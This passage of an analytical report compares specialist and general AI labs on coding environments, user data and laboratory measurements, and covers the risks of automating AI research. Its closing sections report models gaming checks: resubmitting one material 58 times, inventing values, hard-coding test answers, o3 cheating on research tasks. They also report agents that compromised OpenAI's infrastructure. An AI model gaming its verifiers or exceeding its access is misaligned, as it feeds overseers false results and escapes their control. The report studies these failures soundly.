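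One general lab, Alibaba's Qwen team, has already made 807,693 environments from public GitHub projects, almost twice Poolside's total. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained a small model to build them. On a test of 320 pull requests, the model succeeded 78.4% of the time, slightly more often than Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5.

The number of environments matters less than how many suit the model. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started with 36,884 candidate tasks derived from OpenSWE, removed broken and repetitive ones, and kept only the 2,699 that a test model solved one to three times in four attempts. Training on these raised an open Qwen model from 64.0% to 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified. In a smaller comparison, training on a random sample of unfiltered tasks brought no improvement.

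Du's model also beat KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev by 1.4 to 3.4 points in three different agent harnesses, although the KAT model started from a newer base model. Du's team ran these tests itself, on only one benchmark. Still, a few thousand well-chosen public tasks were apparently enough to compete with a company that had built a far larger collection.

In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen3-32B's score from 25.0% to 57.2% using reinforcement learning on about 6,600 repository tasks. Part of the gain came from teaching the model to predict the result of each action, but a version without this step still reached 51.0%.

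A collection of tasks also loses value as the model improves. In one of Du's runs, the share of tasks that the model always solved or always failed, and so learned nothing from, rose from 44.7% to 51.4%. The owner has to keep making harder tasks, so a good system for producing them is probably worth more than any fixed collection. Private environments may also give more protection for very long projects, which most public pools do not cover.

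### Buying them, or learning from another model

A general lab can also buy environments. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment startups, newer labs and frontier labs. Most put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, with rare, complex software tasks reaching $20,000. At the usual prices, 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million.

An exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. That is roughly what the seller would earn by selling the same task to four or five labs, so the higher price does not necessarily mean that exclusive data gives lasting protection. Labs are also building more environments themselves, partly to avoid paying sellers' margins and partly to keep their training plans secret.

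Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that more than 35 companies had started selling RL environments by January 2026. They say Anthropic is often a new seller's first customer, while OpenAI buys from fewer sellers but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams make many of the purchases. Kourabi and Patel also believe buyers are acquiring failed startups just for their private code, which can supply tasks that aren't in any public pool.

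Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and forecasts three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would bring it to only $450 million, less than half the reported figure.

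The sellers' revenue suggests that the market has grown quickly since then. Annualized revenue at Snorkel AI, which sells datasets and environments, grew from about $20 million to more than $350 million within a year, with coding data in greatest demand, according to CFi.CN's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026). *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that even a nine-person company sold finance environments to four leading US labs and had mid-eight-figure annualized revenue.

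A competitor can also learn from another model's outputs. Fu's team had GLM-4.7, a model from Z.ai, attempt the tasks, then trained the Qwen models to imitate about 13,000 of its successful attempts. The team reached its scores without reinforcement learning. A rival could do the same with Laguna S 2.1, whose weights anyone can download, without seeing Poolside's environments. Imitation works best for catching up, since it offers no obvious way to overtake the model being copied.

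Doing without environments altogether is harder for a coding lab, though training on office work improved a model's software engineering in the Surge AI experiment described earlier. Environments are therefore necessary, or at least very useful, but they don't protect their owner for long because rivals can easily obtain them.

### What user data adds

A coding product records which edits users accept, reject or rewrite, and Cursor turns these reactions into training rewards. Cursor measured small gains with live users, and its comparison does not show whether another kind of training could have achieved the same gains.

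Small gains could accumulate over many cycles, but only up to a limit. If users already kept 80% of edits, ten successive gains of 2.28%, the increase Cursor measured, would bring the rate to about 100%. The company would then need a stricter measure of success, such as whether the code still worked six months later, and that feedback would take much longer to arrive.

Kourabi and Patel say user data allowed Cursor and Windsurf to train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Composer's results are consistent with this view. But Cursor also had a strong open base model, a lot of computing power and many synthetic tasks, so the scores do not show how much the user data helped.

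A new company without customers cannot easily collect this kind of user data. General labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI can, because they get feedback as people work with Claude Code and Codex, though privacy agreements may restrict what they can use for training. Google also runs Docs, Sheets and other programs with hundreds of millions of users. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics, more than technology, has kept Google from training its models on those users' behavior. User data therefore protects an established product against small newcomers much better than against the general labs. A specialist might still have an advantage if its users did unusual work or gave more detailed feedback.

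The data is also for sale, at least indirectly. SpaceX bought Cursor, and Cognition bought Windsurf. Other firms sell records of how people work. Constantin (2026) reported that micro1 would spend $1 billion on company data within 12 months (*micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). Shao (2026) reported that Ooak, which licenses corporate data and builds simulated workplaces from it, had passed $100 million in annualized revenue by December (*Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*). Such records may not include the reactions to individual edits that Cursor collects, but they could serve some of the same purposes.

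A competitor could also try to copy the preferences a model has learned from its users. If Composer usually makes small, tidy edits, another model can imitate them, but it would not learn which alternatives users had rejected.

An AI grader can replace some of the users' feedback. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the `median` bug. Two fail, one fixes only the faulty function, and the fourth fixes it but also rewrites three unrelated functions. With tests alone, both successful attempts get the same advantage, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, have a grader inspect the attempts and give each successful one a quality factor *f*. The training program then changes its advantage to

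*A*′ = *A* × *f* / (average *f* of the successful attempts)

If the tidy fix gets a factor of 1 and the sprawling one 0.5, their advantages become 0.67 and 0.33. The total stays the same, but the model learns more from the better solution.

Dong's team, at the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that this improved later results on DeepSWE and reduced steps and tokens. A grader can therefore capture some of the information about quality that tests miss. But it judges by five criteria that Xiaomi chose, and it cannot tell whether a particular customer found the change useful. It also comes from the same family as the models it grades, so it may share their blind spots.

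### Laboratory measurements

Experimental data is much more expensive to copy. Ten laboratories like A-Lab could produce 10,000 results in about seven weeks, instead of the 16 months that one would need, but a rival would first have to build them, hire people to run them and learn to get consistent measurements.

Failed experiments are particularly hard to obtain because researchers rarely publish them. Their value is easy to see in an invented example:

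| Temperature | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 °C | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1,100 °C | 80 | 20 | 25% |

A model trained only on the successes would have 20 examples at each temperature and might predict that both work equally well. With the failures included, 900 °C is clearly the better choice.

A-Lab offers some evidence that private measurements can help, since its record of earlier reactions, including ones that led to the wrong compound, let it skip many recipes. But that benefit was to a planning program, and the gain for a language model could be quite different. The result also doesn't separate the benefit of recording failures from that of recording successes. Periodic's Neon model is more direct evidence that private measurements can help with a specialized task, though only on Periodic's own benchmark.

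Competitors that can't buy the original dataset can still pay for experiments or find a partner to run them, as OpenAI did with Ginkgo. According to Maini, industrial companies often have rich experimental data but lack the newest AI methods to use it. Periodic hopes to serve these companies, but a general lab could approach them too. A company with valuable trade secrets may refuse both labs, or let a lab use the data only for the company's own model.

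A model's outputs probably reveal successes more readily than failures. If Periodic sold a new superconductor, a competitor could analyze a sample and study related compounds, but would still not know about the hundreds of compounds Periodic had tried and abandoned.

Simulation can supply large amounts of cheap data, but it can't fully replace measurements, since most of the compounds that Di Gianluca's team tried to make did not form as predicted. A company with its own measurements can learn where simulations go wrong. But in protein design, results from the free model ESMFold2 suggest that public data may already be good enough to weaken a private company's advantage.

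Public programs could add more laboratory data. Under the US government's Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy chose the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in October 2026 to lead a project that connects AI directly to experiments on catalysis (speeding up chemical reactions). SLAC will also join eight other projects, including work on quantum materials. The program has a shared platform for data, computing and AI tools, according to SLAC (2026). How much this reduces the advantage of private data depends on who may use the measurements, whether they include failed experiments, and whether different laboratories record them consistently. A public dataset on catalysis would be of little use to a company looking for superconductors.

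### Ranking the three

Laboratory measurements probably give the best protection, followed by user data and then coding environments.

| Can a competitor... | Coding environments | User data | Laboratory measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it? | Yes, cheaply (evidence) | Yes, with a popular product (mostly reasoning) | Yes, but slowly and at high cost (evidence) |
| Buy it? | Yes (evidence) | Partly (evidence) | Partly (some evidence) |
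| Learn it from outputs? | Partly (evidence) | Partly (reasoning) | Mostly the successes (reasoning) |
| Do without it? | Partly (early evidence) | Partly (early evidence) | Depends on the field (mixed evidence) |

The evidence is strongest for the low rank of coding environments, because several groups have built large collections of them, published the costs and trained good models on them. User data ranks higher mainly because a competitor needs a popular product to collect it. This requirement does little to protect a specialist whose main competitors are general labs with millions of users.

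Laboratory data ranks highest because it is well documented to be expensive to copy, not because it has been proven to lead to better products. If training on superconductor data does little to help with other materials, Periodic could own data that nobody else can copy but that has few uses.

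## What happened when general labs entered these fields

BloombergGPT, a model for finance, is the best-known earlier case of general models overtaking a specialist one. Bloomberg, which had decades of its own news and financial documents, trained the 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on 569 billion tokens, about half of them financial (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023, *BloombergGPT*). It averaged 62.5% on five public finance tests, compared with 54.4% for BLOOM, an open general model with more than three times as many parameters.

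BloombergGPT's lead over general models did not last the year. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested OpenAI's models on several of the same tasks. On questions that require arithmetic with figures from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76% and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT stayed slightly ahead at picking out names in financial documents.

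This was a poor test of whether financial data helps. By the usual rule of thumb, BloombergGPT took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI had also post-trained GPT-4, while BloombergGPT was a base model. Bloomberg never released the model, so Li's team relied on the company's published scores, which came from different prompts. The comparison with BLOOM is fairer, and there the financial data apparently helped. But a bank choosing a model in 2023 had no reason to adjust for training compute, and OpenAI could compete without Bloomberg's archive, even though the archive was hard to copy.

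### Coding agents from the model makers

In code, the general labs built products as well as better models. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex that spring. In November, after hiring part of Windsurf's team, Google introduced Antigravity, an editor for directing several agents at once.

These products grew very quickly. When Anthropic raised money in February 2026, it said Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion, nine months after general release. OpenAI said that month that more than a million developers had used Codex over the previous month. Both figures have probably risen a lot since. Cursor, which had started earlier, reported annualized revenue near $2.6 billion by June, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026). A general lab had therefore caught up with the leading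 independent product in about a year.

IDC, a market research firm, expected Cursor's focus on coding to become an advantage once the company had enough computing power. Post-training that improves one skill can weaken another, so a general lab has to protect its models' writing and other abilities while it improves their coding. Cursor did not have that constraint. Poolside's experiments with data mixtures showed that the trade-off is real. But Cursor did not keep to coding alone. A month after IDC made this argument, Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which they had also built for legal and financial work.

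### When a supplier is also a rival

A company that rents its models from a general lab can lose access to them when the lab's interests change. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf got Claude back after Cognition bought it in July.

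Cursor had more warning. On August 28, 2026, two weeks after SpaceX finished buying the company, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed a cutoff of November 12. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Cursor could keep its existing OpenAI models until the cutoff but would not get Astra, the next one.

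The violation Musk admitted was distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that Cursor added to this worry because a popular coding tool produces a huge number of outputs from debugging, code review and tool use, which would be excellent training data for Grok. Nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

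Musk's side played the decision down. Musk said he "couldn't care less", according to IDC. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell, who had an interest in making the loss look small, put OpenAI's share of Cursor's model traffic at about 5%, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. Cursor still had Claude, and hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would add computing power to support Claude in Cursor, Euronext reported.

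Anthropic had treated Windsurf differently. IDC thinks Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computing power may explain why. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, a coding company's supply of models can depend on deals it isn't part of.

OpenAI's decision also helps Codex, because programmers who want OpenAI's best models now have fewer good alternatives. This motive is hard to separate from the stated one. But within a week of the notice, GitHub (2026) made GPT-6 Astra available in Copilot, which also competes with Codex. This is some evidence for OpenAI's explanation, since the company was evidently willing to supply some rivals, though Copilot's owner, Microsoft, is also one of OpenAI's largest investors.

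OpenAI extended the arrangement instead of cutting off access on November 12, and programmers could still choose its models when SpaceX renamed the editor at the end of the month. The restriction on new models seems to have had more effect. An autumn version of Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists GPT-5.6 but no GPT-6 model, though it includes recent models from Anthropic and Google.

Users could also get around a cutoff by installing the Codex extension in Cursor, connecting through a cloud provider, or entering a personal OpenAI key, according to OpenAI's help page. A key works only for chat and agents on the user's own computer, not for Cursor's autocomplete, cloud agents or automatic model selection. Cursor still depends on its rivals' models for automatic selection. According to its *Available models*, a business customer that blocks both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 disables the feature.

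The law offers specialists little help when a lab stops supplying them with models. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that European rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who want to leave, but not those whose provider cuts them off. A specialist's best protection is therefore a model of its own that is good enough for most work. Composer and Grok gave Cursor this protection, but Windsurf's own models were new when it lost access to Claude.

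### The labs' science programs

General labs entered science more gradually. OpenAI set up a science team in 2025 under Kevin Weil, who has since left to start Warp Sciences. That October, Anthropic introduced Claude for Life Sciences, which connects its model to research databases and laboratory software. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain, whose targets include superconductors. The laboratory would put DeepMind in direct competition with Periodic Labs. OpenAI has so far relied on a partner's equipment, as in its protein experiments with Ginkgo. In mathematics, which needs no equipment, general labs produced most of the best-known results of 2026.

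Anthropic's best-known result in biology came in September 2026. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. By early October, nobody had established what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there. The Copenhagen team had shared that work with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had steered the search more than the company implied. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could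 not read them, according to The New York Times.

Both accounts can be true, since different groups often find the same thing in the same public databases. An independent discovery in Copenhagen would make the system more likely to be real, but Anthropic's result less original. A full record of the instructions people gave the agents would make it easier to judge how much the agents did alone. General labs could also lose business over the dispute. A drug company that reads about it may hesitate to discuss its unpublished work with a general lab's model, regardless of the lab's privacy rules.

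The search needed no private data, which is the more worrying point for specialist firms. A company whose only advantage is skill at mining public sequences now competes with anyone who can run a thousand agents for a day. Finding out what the enzymes do still requires laboratory work.

### Candidates without recipes

A test in materials science shows the same division between searching and making. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests general models on finding new insulating materials for computer chips. Chipmakers want to stack memory directly on processors, which would save energy by shortening the distance data travels. The insulators they use now conduct heat poorly, so the lower layers of such a stack would overheat.

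A successful candidate had to be a new material that, in simulation, conducted heat well (above 20 watts per meter per kelvin), had a dielectric constant below 10, was reasonably stiff, and had a crystal structure that stayed stable as its atoms vibrated. Each run used between 30 million and 100 million tokens. The model also had to write a recipe for making each material as a thin film. Specialists in film deposition wrote the grading criteria, and a language model applied them after the specialists had checked its grading.

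| Model | Materials found per run | Recipes graded as not worth attempting | Plausible recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 81% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 96% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | – | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 88% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | – | 0 |

All seven models found materials, more than 500 in total, but only one material came with a plausible recipe. Most of the rejected recipes had no reasonable way of producing the intended crystal, and some were dangerous. The grader may have been too strict, but even if it wrongly rejected nine out of every ten good recipes, only about ten materials, or 2% of the total, would have had one.

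Some models also cheated. Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing larger and larger blocks of the same repeating crystal, which the novelty checker wrongly accepted as new. In another run, it made 15 submissions in a row with an invented value for heat conduction, although it had been told to submit calculated values and warned that the grader would recompute them.

Discovered Materials is trying to make the one promising candidate. The company looks for new chip materials, so it benefits if people believe that simulation is not enough. But its result is consistent with the trouble Di Gianluca's team had with predicted compounds, and thin films are harder to make than the simple samples in that study. Newer general models may write better recipes than the models tested here.

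These results support the case for Periodic and Lila. General models can already propose more materials than anyone can test, so a company that knows how to make those materials has a scarce skill. The benchmark included none of the specialists' own models, so it is unknown whether they would write better recipes.

### Where the firms stood in December 2026

The table compares the main companies. In biology, "the frontier" means the best models of any kind, because general models still relied on specialist software for part of their protein design.

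| Firm | Domain | Verifier | Base model | Distance from the frontier | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poolside | Code | Tests | Own | 33 points behind on DeepSWE in July | Licensed its software to Nvidia, which offered jobs to 109 staff |
| Magic | Code | Tests | Own | Unknown | No newer public model since 2024 |
| Cursor | Code | Tests, user reactions | Borrowed, then joint | 4 points behind on a coding index in May | Part of SpaceX; editor renamed Grok Build |
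| Cognition | Code | Tests | Borrowed | Unclear | Sells Devin and owns Windsurf |
| Harmonic | Mathematics | Lean | Unclear | Level at the 2025 Olympiad, later behind | Offers Aristotle to researchers |
| Axiom | Mathematics | Lean | Unclear | Level in formalization, behind on open problems | Publishes large formal libraries |
| Periodic Labs | Materials | Measurements | Probably borrowed | Ahead on its own X-ray benchmark | First model released; industrial customers |
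| Lila Sciences | Biology, materials | Experiments | Unclear | Unknown | Laboratory work for Amazon |
| EvolutionaryScale | Proteins | Laboratory tests | Own | Its successor, ESMFold2, is close to the best | Team joined the nonprofit Biohub |
| Chai Discovery | Antibodies | Laboratory tests | Own | Among the best | Six drug-company partners |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drugs | Laboratory tests, trials | Own | Among the best on its own benchmarks | Raised $2.1 billion; no approved drug |

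The coding firms faced competition from general labs earliest and have changed the most. Slow, expensive verification probably protects the firms in materials and biology to some extent, but they have also had less time to fail. Periodic was founded two years after Poolside, and general labs have only recently begun to build physical laboratories.

Several firms survived, at least for a while, by joining larger organizations. Cursor joined the owner of a general lab, Windsurf joined another coding company, and EvolutionaryScale's team moved to a nonprofit. Such a move can give a team the computing power it lacks, but the new owner decides what the team works on. Poolside avoided a full sale by licensing its software, at the risk of losing most of the people who built it.

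Poolside also published its models' weights and served customers who need to run a model on their own machines. General labs that keep their weights private find it harder to serve these customers, so this business may last. But free models from Chinese companies and Nvidia compete for the same customers, and Tabnine, which also offered private installations, did not sell for a high price.

Low prices gave Composer an advantage, but general labs have begun to match them. On Cursor's price list, Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs a fifth as much per token as the standard version of Composer 2.5 for requests of up to 100,000 input tokens, and the same for longer ones. Haiku may not write code as well as Composer. Cursor now uses its plans to steer people toward cheap models. The $8 plan includes only Grok and Composer, and subscribers to the more expensive individual plans pay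 separately for every token from Claude or GPT.

A physical laboratory is the hardest of these advantages to copy quickly, but a general AI lab with enough money can build one too. It also costs money every day, whether or not it produces results.

### Whether a sale counts as success

Cursor was a great success for its investors. The American Bazaar reports that its value rose from $2.5 billion in January 2025 to $29.3 billion that November. SpaceX paid $60 billion in its own shares, 24 times the January value and about twice the November one. Investors' returns depend on what those shares are worth when they sell. Poolside's investors also did very well from the Nvidia licence.

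One can also argue that these deals vindicate the strategy, since few startup strategies require a company to stay independent forever. Nvidia already had plenty of chips and a large research staff, yet it paid $6 billion for a specialist's methods. SpaceX's AI division had spent heavily on Grok without winning many programmers, and it needed Cursor to catch up. In both cases, a small team that concentrated on code had learned something that a much richer company had not learned on its own.

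But the buyers may have paid for other things. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) describes the agreement as part of SpaceX's effort to catch up in coding tools, and IDC emphasizes Cursor's customers and its place in programmers' daily work. Cursor built much of that business on models rented from other companies, before it trained any of its own. Poolside's founders set out to reach AGI through code, and they sold a licence after losing the computers they needed to try. Neither company reached the frontier alone, even if buyers paid a high price.

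Poolside and Cursor both built valuable methods with far less money than a general lab, but neither succeeded in competing with general labs as an independent company. Their sale prices are therefore good evidence that larger companies want the people who make narrow models, but not that those models can stay at the frontier.

Some deals may neither earn investors a good return nor show that the lab's strategy worked. EvolutionaryScale's commercial plan ended when its team joined Biohub, a nonprofit that is unlikely to have paid as much as venture investors would want. Researchers who use ESMFold2 for free have probably gained the most from the deal.

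## Risks of automating software engineering and AI research

Nvidia and SpaceX paid for specialists' methods to build better AI models themselves. Much of the work of building a model is software engineering, since researchers write training code, prepare data, run experiments and fix what breaks. A good coding agent can help with most of it. If agents speed up the research, better agents will arrive sooner and may speed it up further. Researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement. The main worry is that it could produce new models faster than people can test them and learn to control them.

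### How the cycle could speed up or stall

A lab gives part of its research to agents, which finish experiments sooner. The lab finds improvements sooner, puts them into a new model, and gives that model a larger part of the next round. Suppose each new model makes research *s* times faster, but the next improvement takes *d* times as much work because researchers have already used the easy ideas. Then

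*length of next round* = *length of last round* × *d*/*s*

If the first round takes six months, *s* is 1.5 and *d* is 1.2, the next three rounds take 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months. If *d* is 1.8, those rounds take 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 months, even though the agents improve each round. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliably measured *d*.

Work that agents can't do limits *s*. If coding takes a share *f* of researchers' time and agents make it *k* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

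1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If researchers spend half their time coding, agents that code ten times faster make research 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly reasons that if the other half of the work can't be sped up, researchers have no use for more than twice as much code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Computing power is another limit, because an agent that writes ten experiments still needs GPUs to run them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that computing may matter more as other obstacles shrink, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Some experiments also take a long time. Pre-training Laguna M.1 took roughly three to eight weeks by the earlier estimate, and faster coding would not have shortened the run. Tests on small models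 are quicker, but their results don't always predict how a large model will behave.

People still choose what to work on. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August was high-level planning, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

These limits can loosen, because an agent that finds a more efficient way to train a model saves computing power, and a better model may need less guidance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check that judgment because, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

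### Measurements inside the general labs

OpenAI followed its September report with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November (2026). It estimates how often agents needed no human intervention to finish the research tasks that staff gave them. The table shows its main results beside Anthropic's.

| Measurement | Earlier | Later | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tasks of 2–4 human hours finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | Researchers may have chosen more suitable tasks |
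| OpenAI: tasks of 4–8 human hours finished unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | Same |
| Anthropic: share of research work that Claude led | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Claude supplied some of the ratings |

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Anthropic's 26% figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's rates because Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision.

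The agents' performance also varied widely by task, which OpenAI's average doesn't show. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching over training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running finished models. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said agents had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents.

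Over 11 weeks, METR tried to measure directly whether AI progress at Anthropic had become faster, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the contributions add up, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

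The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmark, and including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4. There was also no comparable lab without AI agents to measure against. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR may have good reasons for its conclusion, but readers can't examine them.

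OpenAI's figures give some grounds for doubt. The forum user Grendel1209 (2026) observed in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July and lines of code per person about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. By Kwa's reasoning, much of the new code may have little value. Alternatively, OpenAI's chips may already have been busy, or researchers may have been running better experiments instead of more of them.

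Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. That is hard to reconcile with the October finding, unless Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely.

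AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic by a useful amount, at least for work with clear goals. It is much less certain that each gain is leading to a bigger one. Mowshowitz thinks full self-improvement is possible in 2027, while Naam makes the skeptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). AI abilities may also become harder to measure as the stakes rise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that this is happening with the abilities used in AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

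In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

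OpenAI has had to slow some of its own work. In July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the container service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted Astra again because of the model's possible hacking ability. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing went to other models. Pausing one model can therefore reduce the risk from that model with little effect on the total amount of research.

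### Poolside and Recursive

Specialist labs use agents in their own research. At Poolside, agents design and run ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a model to see what it contributes. They also watch training runs, investigate faults and analyze results. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* explains that agents work through the same control system as researchers and can look up the full history of past experiments. Poolside expects agents to eventually pursue research directions on their own. It hasn't published a measurement of how much time they save.

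Recursive Superintelligence, led by Richard Socher, mainly works on automating research. Its system, the Eureka Machine, proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose what to try next. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* announced record results on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up low-level GPU programs.

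Flint, a coding model that runs on a laptop, followed four months later. It has 40 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion of them per token. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months, with the Eureka Machine's help on nearly every part.

To choose Flint's design, for example, the system started from a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and tested other arrangements. It chose a larger model that uses fewer parameters at a time, because this seemed likely to give the best mix of speed and coding ability. After training, it looked for ways to store each parameter in fewer bits and found one that needed nearly half as many training steps as the usual method. The compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the original. According to Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop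 coding model built largely by AI*, Socher put the size reduction at 71%, and Nvidia reported that the system's custom code made Flint 55% faster on one of its machines.

These are real engineering results, and Nvidia's figure comes from outside Recursive. But the problems suit automation, because a program can measure speed, size and test scores within minutes or hours. Four months is also not unusually fast. Poolside released Laguna S 2.1, which is about three times as large, 60 days after starting to train it, though Poolside already had its Model Factory and Recursive had to build much of its own equivalent. To find out how much the Eureka Machine contributed, Recursive would have to compare a team that used it with a similar team that didn't.

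Flint doesn't complete the cycle, because a model small enough for a laptop is unlikely to be the best choice for running the next round of research. Recursive warns that users may need to break complex tasks into smaller ones for it. Socher distinguishes truly self-improving research systems from short optimization runs, according to the summary of a talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Flint looks more like many successful optimization runs, with people still setting the overall goal.

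### When a model learns to pass the test

A faster research cycle would be less risky if people could rely on the agents doing the research. Agents trained with reinforcement learning may be unreliable because the verifier rewards any output that passes its checks, even if it is wrong.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the `median` bug. One attempt fixes the function, two add lines that return the expected answers for the tested lists, and seven fail. All three passing attempts get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 1 − 2/9 = 0.78, so the two false fixes together have about twice as much influence on the update as the real one. The model gets better at passing the tests, mostly by learning to cheat. A stricter test can prevent this in one task, but a lab with hundreds of thousands of tasks won't find every weak test.

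Models also cheat on AI research tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, June 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of these tasks, compared with under 1% on a broader set. In the research tasks, o3 could see exactly how its work would be scored. An agent that cheats like this could report a training improvement that doesn't exist, and the lab might build its next model on that result.

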